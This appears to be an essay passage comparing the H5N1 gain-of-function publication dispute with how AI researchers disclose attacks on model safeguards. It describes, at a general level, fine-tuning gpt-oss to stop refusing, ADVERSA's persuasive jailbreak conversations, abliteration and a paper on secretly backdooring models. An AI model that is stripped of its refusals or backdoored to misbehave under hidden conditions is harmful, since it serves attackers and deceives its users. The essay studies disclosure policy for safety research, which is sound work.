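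The board could only advise the journals. NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012) says the journals agreed to consider removing the details only if flu researchers and health agencies that needed the full results had some way of getting them. The compromise therefore depended on a gated release system, which the US government began trying to create.

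### Why vetted sharing proved so hard

In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva, including the researchers and representatives of countries where the virus was circulating. They read the full and shortened papers under strict security, then tried to work out who would qualify for the missing details, who would run the system, how to send the information safely and whether it would stay secret.

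They concluded that nobody could build such a system quickly enough. The people who needed the details worked in many organisations around the world, and the details would be harder to keep confidential as more people received them. The participants also doubted that removing the methods would hide much, because both teams had used well-known techniques and a knowledgeable scientist could probably work out what was missing.

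The Congressional Research Service also describes legal problems. US export rules exempt research that scientists ordinarily publish, but a project can lose the exemption if the government requires a security review before publication. A foreign scientist working in an American laboratory might then need a licence to learn the results. Some countries that supply flu samples could also have seen restrictions as a breach of a 2011 agreement, which ties access to the samples to sharing the benefits of the research. They might then have sent fewer samples.

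The Congressional Research Service thought that enough federal money might overcome these problems, since the US government already vets scientists who handle dangerous pathogens. The 2012 attempt is good evidence that officials can't improvise a vetting system in a few months while journals wait, but it is much weaker evidence against a system built in advance.

### Why the board changed its advice

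The board met again on 29 and 30 March 2012, after the researchers had revised their papers. Members also heard unpublished findings about the virus in nature and a classified security briefing. One author had clarified that the altered virus killed ferrets only when researchers infected them directly, not when the animals caught it through the air.

In NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority concluded that the revised papers would not enable misuse in the near term. They thought the details could help health agencies watch for dangerous changes in the virus, and that withholding them could damage international cooperation. The board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further corrections. The six dissenters believed Fouchier's data would be immediately useful to someone planning harm, and doubted that existing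 surveillance could make much use of it soon.

At the same meeting, officials told the board that they still hadn't found a way to share the details selectively. The board called for one anyway, because it expected other results that only vetted people should see. It had come to see the papers as less dangerous just as selective sharing was proving unavailable, and it never ranked its reasons for the reversal, so nobody can tell whether it would have kept its first advice if a vetting system had been ready.

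The government accepted the new advice in April, and the full studies came out in May and June, one in each journal, according to *WHO offers some guidance on risky H5N1 studies*, an article from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota. The Geneva meeting had recommended leaving the altered viruses in the secure laboratories that already held them, so the methods for making the viruses became public while the viruses themselves stayed under control.

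Nature's editors said they would no longer consider removing key details or limiting access to selected readers, while Science's editors supported an international system for giving sensitive details to people who need them.

### How well the comparison fits model safeguards

For both the flu papers and attacks on safeguards, publishing the result without the method gives much of the warning and withholds the most dangerous part. But this achieves little in either case if specialists can reconstruct the method from the result, as they could with abliteration. NIH also learned how sensitive its own projects were only when the manuscripts reached the journals, when every option was awkward. The US government then ordered earlier reviews. NIH checked 785 projects and classed 10 as needing special care, seven of them on influenza. Teams that attack safeguards could make the same check before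 they start.

The board's draft report lists four features that may justify restricting a flu result: it could lead to substantial harm, the harm could come soon, countermeasures are missing or weak, and misuse takes little further information or skill. NSABB meant these for infectious agents, but they are a reasonable first test for an attack on a safeguard. Countermeasures are nearly always missing or weak once people have downloaded a model, so the decision depends mostly on how much harm the model could do without its safeguard and how much more an attacker would need. An attack that makes a small chatbot swear would not justify restriction. One that restores virology knowledge to a very capable model might, although the attacker would still need a laboratory.

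The two cases differ in who benefits from publication. H5N1 might have evolved the ability to spread between people on its own, and the papers could have helped health agencies notice the change. A language model's safeguards face no natural threat, and the closest equivalent is a business that accidentally weakens a safeguard while fine-tuning. A general warning is enough to alert that business.

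The details also have to reach fewer people in AI than in flu research. Flu surveillance involves laboratories in dozens of countries and depends on foreign governments for samples, whereas safeguard design is a small field with no such dependence. The strongest practical objections raised in Geneva are therefore weaker for AI, and gated release ought to be easier to run.

A two-year Microsoft project suggests that confidential handling can work in biology too. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* reports that AI design tools could alter dangerous proteins enough to get them past DNA manufacturers' screening. The researchers kept the project confidential from its start in late 2023 until they published in Science. However, manufacturers can update their screening, so the researchers had a specific fix to wait for.

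### What OpenAI disclosed about gpt-oss

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how OpenAI attacked the larger of its two gpt-oss models before releasing it. They imagined an attacker who had machine-learning expertise, access to specialised data and at least a million dollars for computing, but could not build such a model from scratch. They trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, and it then refused almost none. They also trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology or in hacking.

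The biology version scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one of OpenAI's four biology tests, and lower on the other three. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its threshold for high risk. The biology version also remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. Training for hacking made little difference. On simulated computer networks, every version scored zero unless the testers gave it hints.

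Wallace and colleagues also published evidence that one of OpenAI's own precautions may have had little effect. OpenAI had used about half as much material from several biology datasets in the model's original training, but the model did roughly as well on biology as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without that reduction. Other developers can learn from this that mild filtering may accomplish little, and the finding gives attackers nothing to run.

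In a paragraph on responsible disclosure, the team acknowledges that its account could inform attackers, but argues that the benefits of openness outweigh this risk because it shares only "high-level details". The paper describes the results, their limitations, the general approach and the kinds of data involved. That is more than the Palisade teams disclosed about their Llama 2 recipe in 2023, but too little for anyone to repeat the work exactly. OpenAI kept the altered models, and outsiders lack the internal data and training software that the team used.

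The missing recipe is a particular problem here because OpenAI was reporting a failure. Someone who breaks a safeguard can prove it by showing what the altered model does, but when a developer says it tried and failed to make a model dangerous, readers need to know how hard it tried. Wallace and colleagues list several ways they may have fallen short, including small training sets and simple tools.

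OpenAI responded by letting selected outsiders examine the method. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that few organisations outside the major laboratories could run such an experiment, so the company asked the outsiders to review the work instead of repeating it. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, saw an early draft, a detailed description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from a trial attack on o4-mini. It made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI ran its experiments on gpt-oss in light of them. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, but the figures in METR's table add up to eight.

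METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review. METR reports that this didn't change its conclusions, but OpenAI did ask it to remove a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper, saying drafts are confidential. The reference concerned METR's request for clear criteria for calling a model high-risk. OpenAI said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not share them with METR. Readers can't see the thresholds either, so they have to trust that the model stayed below them.

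The review improved the experiment and is better evidence than OpenAI's word alone, but it was narrow. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and agreed that the model had not reached the high-risk level.

Outsiders can test the conclusion without the recipe by downloading gpt-oss and attacking it themselves, if they can afford to. A successful attack would refute OpenAI's claim, but by then nobody could recall the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* still appeared at ICLR 2026 despite the missing details.

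### ADVERSA and its missing prompts

In March 2026 an independent researcher withheld a much smaller part of an attack. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) used an AI model to write persuasive requests and sent them to three closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Four of the 15 conversations, which ran for up to ten rounds each, ended with the target model complying, three of them in the first round. The attack used prompting and no tampering, so it is relevant here only for how the researcher handled disclosure.

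Owiredu-Ashley released the evaluation code, the conversation logs, the scores and the judges' reasoning. He withheld the exact prompts that worked, though he described their general style, and he kept two of the five harmful objectives private. Researchers can ask him for the prompts, and "verified AI safety researchers" can ask for summaries of the two objectives.

The other material he released weakens this policy. The paper lists the attacking model among the public items. He had trained that model to write such requests without refusing, so anyone who has it can generate new ones. The logs also record the attacker's prompts as the system creates them, so the policy works only if he removed every successful prompt from the public copies.

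He did not notify any of the three companies before publishing, because he considered the weaknesses already well known. That reason is sound for the general style of attack, but the companies could have used the exact prompts to improve their models. He could have told each company in a single email, which would not have helped attackers.

Withholding the prompts also makes the results harder to check, which matters more than usual for a study this small. Owiredu-Ashley held one conversation for each pairing of model and objective, and stresses that the percentages are not stable properties of the models. A reader who repeats the test with new prompts and gets a different result won't know whether the prompts, the models or chance caused the difference.

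### A public recipe with gated models

Russinovich made nearly the opposite choice with *What the Model Cannot See* (October 2026). The paper is about secretly manipulating a model so that it misbehaves under certain conditions, which is a different problem from removing a safeguard. Russinovich, who works at Microsoft, published the training method, the programs that generate the training data and tools for detecting the manipulation. Researchers must apply for access to the manipulated models, and each request needs separate approval. Microsoft's responsible-AI review approved the release.

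He argues that publishing helps defenders more, because an attacker could reproduce the method easily, while defenders depend on technical details that are easy to get wrong. He gated the models because they are "directly usable artifacts". In terms of attacker tiers, he accepted that competent fine-tuners would have the attack, and tried to keep it from people who can only use a finished model.

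This argument is more careful than those in most attack papers because it separates the decision to publish the attack method from the decision to release the manipulated models. But if the attack is as easy to reproduce as he believes, the gate won't stop anyone who can fine-tune a model, and one such person could upload a manipulated copy for everyone else. The gate does ensure that the first convenient copy doesn't come from Microsoft. It also hinders defenders fairly little, since they already have the detection tools and can apply for the models to test them on.

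The table compares what each group released and who made the decision.

| Case | Public | Held back | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1, first advice (2011) | Conclusions | Methods and detailed data, except for vetted scientists | The board advised and the journals waited |
| H5N1, outcome (2012) | Revised papers with methods | The altered viruses | The journals, after the government dropped its objection |
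| gpt-oss study (2025) | Results, limitations and general approach | Altered models and the full recipe | OpenAI |
| ADVERSA (2026) | Code, logs, scores and the attacking model | Successful prompts and two objectives | The author |
| Hidden manipulation (2026) | Recipe and detection tools | Manipulated models | The author, with Microsoft's approval |

### Who decides which applicants get in

In the AI cases, the people who made the sensitive material also control access to it. Owiredu-Ashley handles requests himself and doesn't explain in his policy how he verifies that someone is a safety researcher. Russinovich's statement gives no criteria beyond research use. OpenAI chose its own reviewers.

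Letting the author control access creates a conflict of interest as well as extra work. The applicant with the best reason to ask may suspect that the result is wrong, and the author can refuse or ignore the request. A researcher at a little-known university may also look less legitimate than a dishonest applicant with an email address at a well-known one.

NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* offers a more systematic approach. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, interviewed more than 20 experts. It recommends that developers apply stricter checks to more dangerous tools and balance security against fair access. It also sets out criteria for judging whether users are legitimate and ways to verify them. Researchers who attack safeguards could adopt similar rules, ideally with someone other than the author deciding who gets access. A coordinator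 such as CERT/CC might do this, but it would need staff who understand the attacks.

### Whether gated material stays private

Gated AI models have leaked before. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first Llama model to researchers who applied. About a week later somebody posted them online for anyone to download, and Meta could not get them back.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients. Suppose each recipient has a 1 percent chance of leaking the material in a given year, and that these chances are independent. With n recipients, the probability of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.99<sup>n</sup>, or about 5 percent for five recipients, 26 percent for 30 and 87 percent for 200. The 1 percent is invented, but the pattern helps to explain why the Geneva meeting had so little faith in sharing the flu details worldwide. It also suggests that limiting access to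 a handful of safeguard designers could prevent a leak for some time.

People can also spread a secret without copying a file. The Congressional Research Service points out that scientists routinely discuss preliminary results at seminars and conferences, so a result may already have spread by the time a government decides to restrict it. An attack that someone can explain in two sentences will spread this way even if access to the files is restricted, but a set of weights or a large dataset won't.

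### When a gate is still useful after the recipe is public

Once a recipe is public, the value of gating the finished product depends on how hard it is to rebuild. Palisade's gated Badllama-3.1-8B is at the easy extreme, since it would cost very little to rebuild. Gating it may keep Palisade from contributing to the problem, but can hardly stop anyone from finding a model that doesn't refuse.

OpenAI's altered versions of gpt-oss are close to the other extreme. Rebuilding them would take specialised data, expert staff and possibly more than a million dollars. If OpenAI had released the files, anyone with suitable hardware could have skipped that work. Keeping them private would have protected people even if OpenAI had published its method in much more detail, although by the company's own figures the models added little to what other open-weight models could do.

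Attacks that restore filtered knowledge are probably in between, since O'Brien and colleagues expect good data to be harder to get than computing time. A team that restored dangerous knowledge with scarce data could publish its method and gate both the dataset and the altered model. Other researchers could test the method on harmless subjects, but only approved applicants could check the dangerous result directly.

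This would work only while the data remained hard to get. If an attacker could use ordinary public text instead, as Qi and colleagues did when they undid TAR with harmless examples, the method would be the valuable part and restricting access to the dataset would protect very little.
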